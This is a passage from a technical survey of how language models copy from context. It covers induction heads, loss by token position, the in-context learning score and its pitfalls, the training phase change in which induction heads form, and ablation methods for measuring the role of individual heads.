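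The ordinary models copied worse as the blocks grew longer and the first copy moved further away. At a total length of 2,048 tokens, the model with full attention had a loss of 13.8 nats, whereas guessing uniformly over its 49,152-token vocabulary would have given 10.8. The model was trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens, so it should have been able to reach the first copy. The unavoidable loss on the first repeated token cannot explain the result, because it adds only about 0.01 nats to the average over a block of 1,024 tokens.

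The cause may be the amount of random text rather than the distance, because the two increase together in this design, and a thousand random tokens are much more unusual input for a model than fifty. In another test, Godey and Artzi hid a seven-digit number in ordinary filler sentences. The same full-attention model found it nearly every time, wherever it was, in contexts of up to 4,096 tokens. So the model can retrieve something from 1,000 tokens back, at least when the surrounding text is ordinary and the prompt includes a question specifying what to find. An experiment could separate the two explanations by keeping the block at 50 tokens and varying the amount of ordinary text between the copies.

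The position encoding is another possible cause. At inference, Godey and Artzi's full-attention models use YaRN, which rescales position encodings to handle contexts longer than those in training. The models were not trained with YaRN. They still found the hidden number, but YaRN might have interfered with the precise attention to neighbouring tokens that copying requires.

It would also help to know the loss on the first copy, which may itself be well above 10.8 nats. If it was 16 nats, then 13.8 on the second copy is a modest copy drop. If it was 12, the repeat made the predictions worse. Comparing the second-copy loss with guessing cannot distinguish these cases, though either would be poor copying. The result should not be generalised to much larger models, because the frontier models in Guo and colleagues' study copied random strings well.

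### Recency, primacy and serial recall

When a token has occurred several times with different successors, a model that predicts by copying could copy any of them. Psychologists study a similar question about human memory. People who study a list of words tend to remember the last ones best (recency) and the first ones fairly well (primacy), and recalling one word often leads them to recall the next. Several groups have used these ideas to study language models.

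Mistry and colleagues trained GPT-2 models and gave them 500 common tokens in random order, followed by an exact repeat. They then averaged the attention scores by lag, the distance from a token's earlier occurrence (the match). In the models trained on Wikipedia text, heads near the input favoured the most recent or the earliest tokens. Heads near the output favoured recent tokens and those just after the match. After the researchers subtracted the recency effect, the scores fell by nearly two-thirds over every three tokens past the match. Induction in these small models is therefore somewhat imprecise, with some of the preference going to tokens further along.

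The post *'Recency bias' in an induction head* tests which of two earlier continuations a two-layer model without MLPs favors. In each 13-token sequence, a token A appears first followed by B, later followed by C, and again at the end, where the model must predict the next token. Across 2,000 random samples for each arrangement, B and C were about equally likely when both were far from the end. When the second A was within four tokens of the end, C became clearly more likely, while B's probability hardly changed.

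The induction head's preference for recent tokens persisted even when the author removed the position embeddings. The author tentatively suggests that many first-layer heads output an average over all the tokens so far, and an average of many unrelated vectors is shorter than an average of a few. The vector's length therefore carries some information about position, even though the model didn't learn to encode it there.

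Not all larger models have this bias. In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) repeated one token 3 to 40 times, with ten random tokens after each occurrence, and ended the prompt with the repeated token. They averaged the next-token probabilities over 5,000 prompts per condition. All seven models gave higher probability to the tokens that had immediately followed the repeated one. In Mistral, the probability was higher for tokens that followed later occurrences, and in Falcon-Mamba for those that followed earlier ones. In Gemma, the highest probabilities moved from the middle of the prompt to the end as the number of occurrences increased. The probabilities were small, and in Mistral they fell from around 5% with three occurrences to under 1% with 40. Some fall is inevitable because the probability is split among more tokens.

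Heads within a single model can also differ in which copy they attend to. In Saanum and Schulz's seven copies of the Shakespeare phrase, one head attended mostly to the latest copy, another to the first, and a third to all of them about equally. A scoring method that counts only the most recent occurrence would miss the head that attended to the first copy, although that head could copy just as well.

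A single repeated token is a much weaker cue than a whole repeated block. In *Temporal Dependencies*, Bajaj and colleagues gave models 500 common words in random order, then repeated the word from the middle of the list. They averaged the results over 5,000 shuffles to remove the effect of meaning. Three of the four instruction-tuned models assigned the highest probability to the word that had followed the repeated word in the list, a pattern the researchers call serial recall. The fourth, Llama, showed only a slight rise in probability for that word.

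Even the clear peaks in probability were low. With a single head disabled, the mildest intervention the researchers tabulate, Mistral gave the next word an average probability of 4.3%, Qwen 0.42%, Gemma 0.35% and Llama 0.07%. Guessing evenly among the 500 words would give 0.2%. But low probabilities are reasonable, because one repeated word is little evidence that a whole list is about to repeat. An ideal predictor that knew the 500-word pool and assigned a prior probability of one in a million to copying from each earlier position would give the next word only about 0.25%.

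A second experiment confirms that a model's response to the single-word cue understates what it can do. Bajaj and colleagues showed models lists of 14 letters, each followed by an exact copy, and had them reproduce a new list. Llama learned this task well enough for the researchers to study it, despite its nearly flat response to the single word. Mistral, which had responded most strongly to the single word, did not learn the task reliably.

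Longer cues also allow a model to tell similar passages apart. *Beyond Semantics* placed five three-token episodes among random tokens, 200 tokens apart. All five had the same middle token, so that token alone could not identify an episode. The prompt ended with the first two tokens of one episode. Averaged over 500 shuffles, the four transformers usually gave the correct third token the highest probability, but the third tokens of the other episodes often had smaller peaks. One would expect this pattern from a mixture of two-token and one-token matching. According to the abstract, retrieval was weakest for episodes in the middle, but according to the detailed results, four of the seven models generally did better on later episodes.

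### From copying to the heads behind it

Two of the models in *Beyond Semantics*, Mamba and Falcon-Mamba, have no attention heads. They keep a running summary of the text instead of accessing earlier tokens directly. They still favoured the tokens that had followed the repeated one, though they were less reliable on the five episodes. Some copying from random context is therefore possible without induction heads.

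Transformers can also copy in more than one way. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* describes models trained with an extra penalty on prefix-matching attention. At two penalty strengths, the prefix-matching scores fell, but the models still learned to repeat random sequences. In one example, the attention pattern showed that the model read the information it needed from one position away from the usual target. A standard prefix-matching score would miss such heads, even if a large copy drop suggested that the model was copying.

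High-scoring heads may contribute little to a given task. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) ranks heads by the product of their prefix-matching and copying scores on 200 blocks of 50 digits, operators and common mathematical tokens, with each block repeated once. Seven of the top 20 heads in Gemma and five in Llama were also among the 20 that mattered most when these small models took an answer from their written-out arithmetic, which is largely a matter of copying a number. Both overlaps are far larger than chance would produce. In Qwen the overlap was two heads, which is close to chance.

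The test also doesn't measure how often a model copies in ordinary text. Opportunities to copy are common there. Godey and Artzi found that about 60% of the tokens in a popular collection of educational web pages had appeared earlier in the same 4,000-token context. But many of those tokens must be words like "the" and "of", which a model can often predict from grammar alone.

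## Loss by position in ordinary text

The repeated-random-token test measures whether a model can copy. To measure how much a model gains from context in ordinary text, researchers plot loss by position for web pages, books and articles. The loss falls steeply over the first few tokens, then more and more slowly for hundreds or thousands of tokens, with no copy drop.

### Why the decline is smooth

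In the random-token test, every sequence starts repeating at the same position, so the drop stays sharp when researchers average over sequences. Ordinary documents repeat themselves in different places. One article uses a surname for the second time at token 30, another at token 400, and most contain many short repeats instead of one long one. Each repeat may lower the loss suddenly in its own document, but at any given position only some documents are in the middle of one. The average is therefore

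L(i) = r(i) × (loss on tokens the model can copy) + (1 − r(i)) × (loss on other tokens)

where r(i) is the share of documents in which the model can copy the token at position i. Suppose that copyable tokens always cost 1 nat and other tokens always cost 4. If r(i) rises gradually from 5% at position 50 to 18% at position 500, the curve slopes gently from 3.85 nats to 3.46, although no single token costs anything but 1 or 4.

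Averaging can also hide sudden changes during training. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang (2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens across more than a hundred training runs. Models learned to predict each token mostly within a short stretch of training, while the average loss fell smoothly.

But the curve would also slope down if the model never copied anything. The lowest average loss that any predictor can reach with n tokens of context is the entropy of the next token given those n tokens. More context cannot raise this minimum, at least if the statistics of the text stay the same throughout, because a predictor could always ignore the extra tokens. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) assumes that this minimum falls as a power of n. The opening of a text shows its language, subject and style, which help predict later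 words that have not yet appeared. One would therefore expect a smooth decline with or without copying.

### Kaplan and colleagues' curves

The method goes back to Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, who suggested two reasons for the power law they found: long-range correlations in language, or something about how transformers are built and trained. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) supports the first, because it shows that the shape of the curve depends heavily on the data. Loss followed a power law plus a constant in its language and video models, but in its image models loss was highest on the first pixels and near the centre of the picture. *Temporal Scaling Law for Large Language Models* (2024) replaces the power law with a hyperbola that levels off at a constant. The choice matters mainly for extrapolation, since a pure power law approaches zero loss, which no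 predictor of real text can reach.

Kaplan and colleagues also trained LSTMs, an older kind of network that keeps a running summary of the text and has no attention heads. The LSTMs predicted early tokens as well as transformers did but fell behind on later ones. This fits the idea that copying matters, because attention can reach any earlier token directly, whereas an LSTM has only its summary. But any other use of distant text would produce the same gap.

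In the other comparison, some models were trained on sequences of only eight tokens. Even modest-sized ones beat the largest full-context models on the first few tokens, because they could devote all their capacity to those tokens. Training context length therefore affects the early part of a position curve, and so affects any measure that subtracts late loss from early loss.

### The in-context learning score

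Olsson and colleagues reduced the curve to one number, the in-context learning score. Written as L(50) − L(500), it is higher when the 450 additional tokens of context improve the model's predictions more. They chose the two positions somewhat arbitrarily, but the language and type of a text are usually clear by the 50th token, and the 500th is near the end of the 512-token examples they used.

The sign of this score varies, so readers need to check which convention is in use. Olsson and colleagues formally define the score as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, which is negative when context helps, so a plotted line goes down as the model improves. But when they present their main result, they describe the same score as the 50th-token loss minus the 500th. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) uses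 the positive version. It also averages the loss over positions 40 to 60 and over positions 490 to 510, to reduce the effect of an odd value at a single position.

Olsson and colleagues ran every model on the same 10,000 examples. If the loss on a single token has a standard deviation of about 3 nats, the standard error is 0.03 nats for each position's average and about 0.04 nats for the score. That is precise enough to distinguish a score of 0.40 from zero, but not from 0.43 if the two scores were measured on separate sets of text.

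In all the models with more than one layer, the drop in loss from the 50th token to the 500th grew abruptly early in training. After that, it was about 0.4 nats in each of them, from a tiny two-layer model to one with 13 billion parameters. The right token's probability, taken as a geometric mean, was therefore about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th.

Olsson and colleagues found similar results when they compared various earlier positions with the last token of an 8,192-token context in their larger series of models. The models' scores differed only slightly, and for some starting positions the smaller models scored higher.

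This is puzzling because larger models predict better at every position, and one might expect them to use context better too. Olsson and colleagues give a partial explanation. They found that large models gain most of their advantage over small ones within the first ten tokens, after which the loss falls by a similar amount in both. A large model's greater knowledge of the world may let it infer more from the first few words, leaving less to learn from the rest. Around token 100 the gap narrows slightly, perhaps because the small models are picking up easy information that the large models have already used.

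That explains where the curves separate, but not why they then run parallel. Reducing the loss by a further 0.4 nats is probably harder when it is already lower, so the large models may well be doing something more sophisticated with the context. Olsson and colleagues could not explain why the larger models' greater ability would so closely offset the greater difficulty. They suggested that the information in the context may overlap little with what larger models have already learned, in which case the remaining gains would not get harder.

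Part of the puzzle arises because the score measures context use by subtracting one loss from another. Kaplan and colleagues reported that loss falls with token position as a steeper power law in larger models. Suppose a small model has a loss of 4 nats at the 50th token and a large one 2.5, and both improve by 0.4 nats by the 500th. The small model's loss has then fallen by 10% and the large model's by 16%, which correspond to power-law exponents of 0.046 and 0.076. The score can therefore stay constant as models get larger while the exponent grows, so the two measures can support opposite conclusions about whether model size affects context use.

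### When a higher score comes with worse predictions

A model's score can also rise because it predicts early tokens badly. Kapl and colleagues' October 2026 comparison contains a clear example. They trained three models in the 3-billion-parameter class on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. The baseline has 36 separate layers. The depth-grown model started with four layers, and the researchers repeatedly duplicated the middle four until it also had 36. The looped model has 28 separate layers but runs a block of eight of them twice, so it does as much computation as a 36-layer model.

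On 10,000 long educational web documents, the loss of the looped and depth-grown models fell more between early and late tokens than the baseline's did. But both models predicted early tokens worse than the baseline, especially the first eight. At the 500th token, the later position used in the score, neither had a lower loss than the baseline. The depth-grown model matched the baseline only at around position 1,000, but its later predictions were good enough to give it a lower average loss over the whole context. The looped model still had a higher loss than the baseline at the end of the 4,096-token context.

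A model's score minus the baseline's equals its extra loss at the early position minus its extra loss at the late one. If a model is 0.10 nats worse than the baseline at token 50 and 0.04 nats worse at token 500, its score is 0.06 nats higher, even though it predicts worse at both positions. Kapl and colleagues warn that a higher score can hide worse predictions, and they report the early and late losses separately. The score can also mislead in the other direction. In their models, it declined during training because early predictions improved more than late ones.

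The looped model may still be better at using context. It solved more grade-school maths problems than the baseline with every number of worked examples tested, though only slightly more with eight, and disabling its induction heads worsened its later predictions more than it did the baseline's. But the score cannot establish that the looped model predicts text better. Kapl and colleagues also trained each language model only once, so small differences between the curves could be due to chance.

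### Splitting tokens by what came before

A more informative analysis separates tokens that the model could have copied from those that it could not. A loose test is whether the token occurred earlier in the text, and a stricter one is whether it occurred earlier after the same preceding token. In an article that keeps mentioning Michael Jordan, the "Jordan" after the second "Michael" meets the stricter test. A repeated "the" that follows a new word meets only the looser one.

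Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, used the stricter split to investigate why models without attention predicted text slightly worse than transformers. They picked out tokens that completed a pair found earlier in the context, provided that the pair had occurred no more than 1,250 times in the training data. The limit excludes pairs such as "of the", which a model could have memorized. In the Pile, a large collection of mixed text, 6.4% of tokens qualified. The losses below are in nats:

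| Model | Parameters | All tokens | Repeated rare pairs | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 125 million | 2.40 | 0.77 | 2.52 |
| Transformer | 360 million | 2.25 | 0.69 | 2.36 |
| Hyena | 158 million | 2.45 | 1.61 | 2.51 |
| Long convolution | 128 million | 2.83 | 3.24 | 2.80 |

Hyena and the long-convolution model combine earlier tokens using filters that stay the same whatever the text contains, so they cannot easily search for a match at an arbitrary distance. Hyena's overall loss is 0.05 nats higher than the smaller transformer's. Its loss is 0.84 nats higher on repeated rare pairs and the same on other tokens. Repeated rare pairs make up 6.4% of all tokens, so they account for the entire 0.05-nat gap. Arora and colleagues attributed 82% of the gap to these tokens on average across the models they compared. A transformer with 70 million parameters predicted them better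 than a Hyena model 20 times its size.

The two transformers in the table also offer some evidence about why the score is constant. The larger one's loss is 0.08 nats lower on repeated rare pairs and 0.16 nats lower on all other tokens. Repeated rare pairs are so few that they account for only about 3% of the overall improvement, and the rest came from tokens that did not require recalling a rare pair. This fits Olsson and colleagues' suggestion that large models benefit from what they learned in training, although two small models are weak evidence for it.

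Comparing the long-convolution model with the smaller transformer gives a rough estimate of how much copying lowers the loss. The long-convolution model's loss on repeated rare pairs is about 2.5 nats higher, or 0.16 nats averaged over all tokens. If a similar figure held for Olsson and colleagues' models, exact copying of rare pairs would explain roughly 40% of the 0.4-nat score. Copying more broadly could explain more, because this estimate leaves out common pairs and approximate matches.

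The split has its own bias because it counts a token as a repeated pair only if copying would have been right. If the article on Michael Jordan later mentions Michael Jackson, a model that copies will wrongly predict "Jordan", and that mistake raises the loss on the other tokens. A model that copied at every opportunity would have very low loss on repeated pairs, so researchers need to report both groups.

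Later studies have refined the split. *Just read twice* (2024) scores only the last 1,024 tokens of each 2,048-token sequence, so every scored token has at least 1,024 tokens before it. One of its analyses tests long-distance recall by counting a repeat only if the two occurrences are at least 1,024 tokens apart. Godey and Artzi use models with a built-in copy head and group tokens by the copying probability these models assign before the next token is known. This grouping doesn't use the correct answer, but it depends on how the particular model copies.

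Their figure of about 60% for repeated tokens in web text uses the looser split, and it greatly overstates how much models need to copy, because common words recur whatever a text is about and a model can often predict them without copying. If "the" makes up 5% of a text and is spread evenly, it has a 99% chance of appearing in any 100 tokens. Even a word that makes up only one token in 1,000 has an 86% chance of appearing in any 2,000 tokens.

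Godey and Artzi's copy head provides another estimate of copying. In a model with 135 million parameters, it contributed about 9% of the weight in the final predictions. This may underestimate copying, because the rest of the model can copy too. But some of the head's copying was probably unnecessary. In a version that read individual bytes, which repeat constantly, the head contributed 11% of the weight, yet the model predicted no better than one without it.

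### Other reasons for the loss to change

A loss curve by position in ordinary text can show that a model predicts later tokens better, and curves for two models on the same documents can show whose loss falls more. Several things other than copying could cause this drop, and they have to be ruled out before it can be attributed to copying.

Topic is the hardest of these to remove. The first half of a recipe makes "oven" and "flour" more likely in the second half, whether or not either word has appeared. If "flour" has appeared, the looser split puts it among the repeated tokens, so a benefit from the topic looks like copying. Researchers could replace the earlier text with another document on the same subject, keeping most of the topic but removing the specific names and phrases. If the loss on repeated names then rose sharply, copying would be the more likely explanation.

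The mix of tokens in each group also changes along a text. At position 20, the tokens that have not yet appeared include many common words. By position 2,000, they are mostly rare words and names, which are harder to predict. The loss on new tokens could therefore rise with position even if the model were getting better at predicting every kind of word. Comparing tokens of similar frequency reduces this problem.

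The same token can be scored twice, once with a long stretch of preceding text and once with a short one. Its inherent difficulty cancels out, so the difference in loss measures what the extra context contributed. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, cite two methods from 2025 that compare losses this way. The difference can still reflect information about the topic as well as copying.

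Short documents end before the later positions, so if they drop out of the average, the two ends of the curve describe different sets of texts. Kapl and colleagues avoided this by keeping only documents longer than the model's context and running each one separately, so all 10,000 contributed to every position. Their results therefore apply to long educational pages, which may repeat names and phrases more often than short ones do. Losses from models with different vocabularies are not directly comparable, because if one model's tokens are longer, 500 of them cover more text and each carries more information.

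Loss can also rise with position because of the model's own limits. Godey and Artzi tested their ordinary models on PDF documents of 16,000 tokens. The loss began to rise after about 1,000 tokens, well within the training length of 4,096, and the full-attention model's predictions broke down beyond 4,096. Versions of the same models with a copy head kept improving to the end of the documents, so the text had not become harder to predict. A researcher who measured only the ordinary models could have concluded that distant context doesn't help prediction.

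## How the copy drop appears during training

Each saved checkpoint of a model has its own position curve, and researchers can set these curves side by side to see when the model learned to use its context. Olsson and colleagues borrowed this idea from Kaplan and colleagues and drew the result as a heat map, with training time along one axis, token position along the other and colour for loss. The table below is a miniature version with made-up losses, in nats:

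| Token position | After 1 billion training tokens | After 4 billion | After 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.1 | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| 50 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| 500 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

Each row is the training curve for one token position, and each column is the position curve for one checkpoint. The in-context learning score, L(50) − L(500), is the difference between two entries in the same column. Here it rises from 0.1 to 0.4 and then stays there, although both losses keep falling.

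The researchers also plotted the derivative of the loss with respect to the logarithm of position. This measures how much the loss changes when the context grows by a given percentage, which suits a curve that falls steeply at first and then flattens. In the made-up example, doubling the context between positions 50 and 500 lowers the loss by an average of 0.03 nats at the first checkpoint and 0.12 at the second. In the real models, the loss largely stopped improving at around token 50 early in training, but later in training it kept improving well past that point. Because the plot covers every position, it shows that the change did not depend on choosing tokens 50 and 500 for the score.

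### The phase change

Olsson and colleagues found that models moved abruptly from the first pattern to the second. They studied 34 models with 1 to 40 layers and up to 13 billion parameters, and trained each once. They saved 200 snapshots of each small model and 14 or 15 of each full-scale one. In models with more than one layer, the score rose within a narrow window from below 0.15 nats to about 0.4, where it stayed. More than three-quarters of the final score appeared in that window, which they called the phase change.

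Induction heads formed in the same window, as measured by their prefix-matching scores. The training loss curve also had a bump there, the only place in training where it briefly became steeper instead of continuing to flatten. The curve averages over thousands of tokens of every kind, so a visible change must have affected many predictions. One-layer models had no bump, formed no induction heads and never gained much from context.

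The paper gives the window as 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens in its main argument, but as about 1 to 3 billion for the small models in its technical details. The earlier range is probably right for the small models, because the researchers reduced weight decay (a pressure that keeps weights small) at around 5 billion tokens and say this was well after the phase change.

But the earlier range overlaps with warm-up, the gradual increase in the learning rate over the first 1.5 billion tokens. The researchers' statement that the phase change did not correspond to any scheduled change in training is therefore slightly too strong. Still, warm-up alone cannot cause the phase change, since the small one-layer models had the same schedule and no phase change.

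### The Dursleys and Mrs Potter

To see what the models had learned, Olsson and colleagues compared the loss on each token of the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* at the start and end of the phase change. Most of the changes were on tokens that occur several times in the text. The phrase "the Dursleys" recurs throughout the paragraph. The tokenizer splits it into four tokens, and the last, "leys", became much easier to predict. The first "Mrs Potter" became harder to predict, because "Mrs" had occurred twice before, each time followed by "Dursley", and the model now predicted "Dursley" again.

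The second change is better evidence of copying. Many kinds of learning could make "leys" easier to predict, including learning how English surnames end. It is much harder to think of a general improvement that would make a correct word less likely, but copying would cause this mistake. The mistake is also evidence against a simpler mechanism, in which the model favours every token it has already seen. That mechanism should have made "Potter" easier to predict, because "The Potters" appears at the end of the previous sentence, provided the model splits "Potter" and "Potters" into tokens in the same way.

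Copying can cause such errors and still lower the average loss. After its first appearance, "Mrs" occurs four more times in the paragraph, and "Dursley" follows it three of those times.

The researchers present this single paragraph as an anecdote. It is good evidence that the models began to copy during the phase change, but not that induction heads did the copying.

### Coincidence and cause

Induction heads and the higher score appeared together in so many models that chance is an unlikely explanation, and a shared cause is more plausible. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the model may be learning to combine layers at this point, which lets later heads use the output of earlier ones. Induction heads need this ability, but so do many other possible circuits, and some of those might account for part of the higher score. Results from the one-layer models can't resolve this, because those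 models have no layers to combine.

The timing is also less precise for the full-scale models. The researchers saved snapshots at doubling intervals, at about 1.1, 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens for most of these models. Only one snapshot falls between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, so two changes a billion tokens apart could look simultaneous. The small models provide much better evidence because they have a snapshot about every 50 million tokens.

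All models trained on the same dataset saw the same text in the same order, so the 34 models are not 34 independent tests. Small models trained only on books went through the phase change in the same way, which is some evidence that it doesn't depend on one particular dataset.

The loss at token 50 continued to fall after the phase change, so a constant score does not mean that the models kept using context in the same way. The researchers therefore consider the case for induction heads stronger at the phase change than at the end of training.

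### Why the change is abrupt

An induction head depends on several parts that are of little use separately. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied how these parts develop in two-layer models without MLPs. Each sequence contained two images, each followed by a label, and then one of the images again, and the model had to predict that image's label. Labels changed at random between sequences, so the model had to read the answer from the context. The loss first levelled off at 0.69 nats, the loss from splitting probability evenly between the two labels in the context. It then fell suddenly to almost zero as induction heads formed.

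The researchers then held parts of the circuit at their correct behaviour from the start of training and let the model learn the rest. When they supplied everything the first layer does, the loss fell suddenly after about 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. When they supplied the whole matching operation, leaving the model to learn only how to copy the label to its output, the loss fell smoothly with no plateau. They concluded that three parts interact: passing the previous token forward, matching, and copying.

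A simplified version of their toy model shows why such an interaction produces a sudden fall. Suppose the model's output is the product of three numbers, a, b and c, and the target is 1. With a loss of ½(1 − abc)², gradient descent changes a at a rate of bc(1 − abc). When all three numbers are 0.1, this rate is 0.01. When they reach 0.5, it is 0.22, about 22 times as high. If b and c start at 1, a changes fastest at the start and there is no plateau.

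*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* derives the order in which the parts of an induction head appear during training. Its simplified two-layer model receives N items, each followed by a label, and must recall the label of one item. The authors prove that training can change the weights in only 19 independent ways, and their experiments show that just three of these matter for the induction head.

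At first the model attends evenly to the whole context, so it receives an average of everything in it. The right label makes up only about 1/N of that average, but this is enough for the output weights to learn to use it. The second layer then learns to match the item. It can do this because the untrained first layer already passes a faint trace of each item to the label after it. Once the output weights and the second layer work, the first layer quickly learns to attend to the previous item. The total time is proportional to N².

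The proof of this order and timing relies on the strong assumptions that all weights start at zero, every update uses the full distribution of possible sequences, only the three important parameters can change, and the right answer is always the last label. In practice, a model that could change all its parameters learned in much the same way as one restricted to the three.

A model can also learn gradually while its loss is flat. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer model to add neighbouring numbers. Its attention to the correct positions rose steadily while the loss hardly moved, and only later did the loss fall suddenly. This suggests that attention scores may show learning has begun before the loss does, although the task was not copying.

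### Predicting when induction heads form

Published estimates of when induction heads emerge range from 64 million to 3 billion training tokens. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, explain much of this range by batch size (the number of sequences in each update) and context length. They trained 50- to 350-million-parameter models on a billion tokens of web text, and added six models from Pythia, an open family with early checkpoints. For each model they tracked the highest prefix-matching score of any head, fitted three straight lines to it and took the first bend as the point of emergence. Across 35 models, the number of updates before that point was roughly

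U = 575,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where B is the batch size and C is the context length in tokens. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates by 23% but increases the number of training tokens by 55%. Model size made no detectable difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. This agrees with the 2022 finding that small and large models changed at about the same time.

The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986. This overstates the formula's accuracy, because both numbers are a number of updates multiplied by the same B and C. In a stricter test, predicting the number of updates for models left out of the fit, the formula explained 77 to 93% of the variance.

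The formula does not transfer well to the small models from 2022. They processed about 128 sequences of 8,192 tokens per update, so the formula predicts roughly 0.4 billion tokens, compared with the reported 1 to 3 billion. Their context was four times longer than any used in the fit. Their warm-up was also far longer, at 1.5 billion tokens instead of 10 million, and the low learning rate during warm-up may well have delayed the formation of the heads. The formula also predicts the first bend, where the change begins, so its estimate is earlier than one for the whole window would be.

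Induction heads form earlier with longer contexts in Aoyama and colleagues' formula, but later in the N² proof, probably because the tasks differ. In the proof, a longer context adds wrong answers to choose from, and the model still learns from only one prediction per sequence. In ordinary text, a longer context also provides more predictions per update and more repeated pairs of tokens. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that these benefits level off while finding the right token keeps getting harder, so the formula may fail for very long contexts.

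They also tested how much repetition the training data needs for induction heads to form. They generated text from the statistics of real word pairs, varying the share of tokens that had already occurred in the context (frequency) and how often such a token had the same successor as before (reliability). At a frequency of 10%, induction heads formed when reliability was 30% or more, but not when it was 10 or 20%. At a reliability of 10%, they did not form even at a frequency of 90%. One possible reason is that common pairs recur about that often by chance, so the earlier text would add little to what the model can memorize.

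### One change or many

Aoyama and colleagues found that measures of copying on repeated random tokens changed at nearly the same time, as one would expect if models learned to copy in a single step. The correct token's average rank in the model's predictions improved together with the prefix-matching score, and accuracy rose slightly later. Accuracy improves only when the correct token ranks first, whereas loss falls as soon as that token's probability rises. The copy drop should therefore appear before accurate copying does.

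Sudden learning also occurs outside the phase change, however. Wang found sudden drops in the loss on individual tokens throughout training. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the midpoints of these drops, or "learning times", were spread across the whole 300-billion-token run but became less frequent as training went on. In three runs with different random seeds, the same tokens were learned at similar times.

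The sudden improvement on "leys" is unremarkable in itself, since most tokens that a model learns to predict probably improve suddenly. The phase change stands out because so many repeated tokens improved together. Researchers could test how closely these improvements coincide by comparing when the model learns tokens that complete a repeated pair with when it learns other tokens.

The strongest evidence against a single change comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*. The title refers to "grokking", a sudden improvement on new examples long after a model has fitted its training data. The researchers trained models with 162 million parameters on 40 billion tokens. The in-context learning score levelled off at about 0.5 nats after 1.9 billion tokens, and the training loss stabilised after about 5 billion. Yet accuracy on a copying test was still low at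 10 billion tokens and surged only at 15 billion.

This test was much harder than predicting the next token of a repeat. The prompt contained 50 random sequences, averaging 18 tokens each, followed by the first 12 tokens of one of them. The model had to write the remaining tokens, and an answer counted only if the whole ending was correct. If errors were independent, a model that gets each token right 50% of the time would complete a six-token ending on about 2% of prompts. At 80% per token it would succeed on 26%, and at 95% on 74%. Part of the late surge could therefore come from steady improvement on single tokens. The average loss on the correct endings at each checkpoint would show how much of the surge this explains.

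Lv and colleagues also found that models reached similar accuracy after about 38,000 updates whether they used small or large batches. Under the formula, larger batches need fewer updates, but batch size seems to matter little once it is large enough. In Aoyama and colleagues' models with the same context length, the number of updates before induction heads emerged fell from about 3,200 to 970 as the batch grew from 16 sequences to 128, and then only to about 810 at 512. Lv and colleagues' batches were all larger than 128, with 256 to 1,024 sequences counting all eight processors.

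The same comparison suggests a long delay between the first induction heads and reliable copying. Aoyama and colleagues trained with batches of 512 sequences and a context of 1,024 tokens, and induction heads began to emerge after about 0.4 billion training tokens. Lv and colleagues used the same batch size and context length and saw accuracy surge after about 35 times as many tokens, although the two studies used different models and data.

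Heads that form later may account for some of this delay. Lv and colleagues tracked heads in only one model, where induction heads appeared in the shallower layers first and then in deeper ones. If the deeper heads made long copies reliable, disabling them in a late checkpoint should reduce accuracy on the hard test much more than it increases the loss on a simple repeat.

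## Removing attention heads from trained models

Induction heads form at about the time the in-context learning score jumps, but a shared cause could produce both changes. Researchers can test the heads' role more directly by disabling them in a trained model and measuring the loss again, a method called ablation. The model's weights don't change, so any rise in the loss comes from the heads' missing output or from how later parts of the model respond to its absence.

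### Zero, mean and pattern-preserving ablation

Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zeros at every position. This is simple but can make a head look more important than it is. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit of "the" at every position in every text, and the rest of the model has adjusted to this during training. Zeroing the head divides the odds of "the" by about 7.4, which raises the loss even though the head carried no information about the context.

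Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over many texts. This keeps the part of the output that is constant across texts and removes only what the head drew from the particular text. Yin and Steinhardt chose this method because replacing the output with zeros may give later layers inputs unlike those they received in training, although they reached the same conclusions with zero ablation.

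The result also depends on which texts are averaged. A function-vector head's average output over prompts for a single task would still represent that task, so substituting it would do little damage, whereas an average over many tasks mixes their representations.

For their main results, Olsson and colleagues used pattern-preserving ablation, which requires running the model twice. In the first run, they record where every head attends. In the second, they set one head's output to zero and force all the heads to attend exactly as before. Later heads can no longer pass on information from the zeroed head, but where they attend does not change.

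If induction heads' attention is held fixed, removing a previous-token head may do little harm, even when the head is important, because previous-token heads contribute to copying mainly by determining where induction heads attend. A full ablation, which lets later attention change, reveals the dependence on these heads, as it did in Fittschen and colleagues' model.

*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* zeroes the outputs of selected heads and leaves their queries, keys and attention weights unchanged. This is a full ablation because later heads can still change where they attend, though the description can be mistaken for pattern-preserving ablation. As a control, the study also removes the same number of random heads from each layer, since removing almost any head can do some damage.

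### The extra loss at each position

To see where in a text a head matters, researchers subtract one position curve from another:

extra loss at position i = L(i) without the head − L(i) with the head

The loss curves with and without the head come from the same documents, so differences in difficulty between positions cancel out. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, removing a copying head should barely raise the loss during the first pass or on the first repeated token, but should raise it a lot from the second repeated token onwards.

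In ordinary text, the extra loss should grow gradually as more tokens become copyable. In the earlier example, the loss was 1 nat on copyable tokens and 4 nats on all others, and the copyable share rose from 5% at position 50 to 18% at position 500. If removing the copying heads raises the loss on copyable tokens to 4 nats, the extra loss is 0.15 nats at position 50 and 0.54 nats at position 500. The in-context learning score falls from 0.39 nats to zero.

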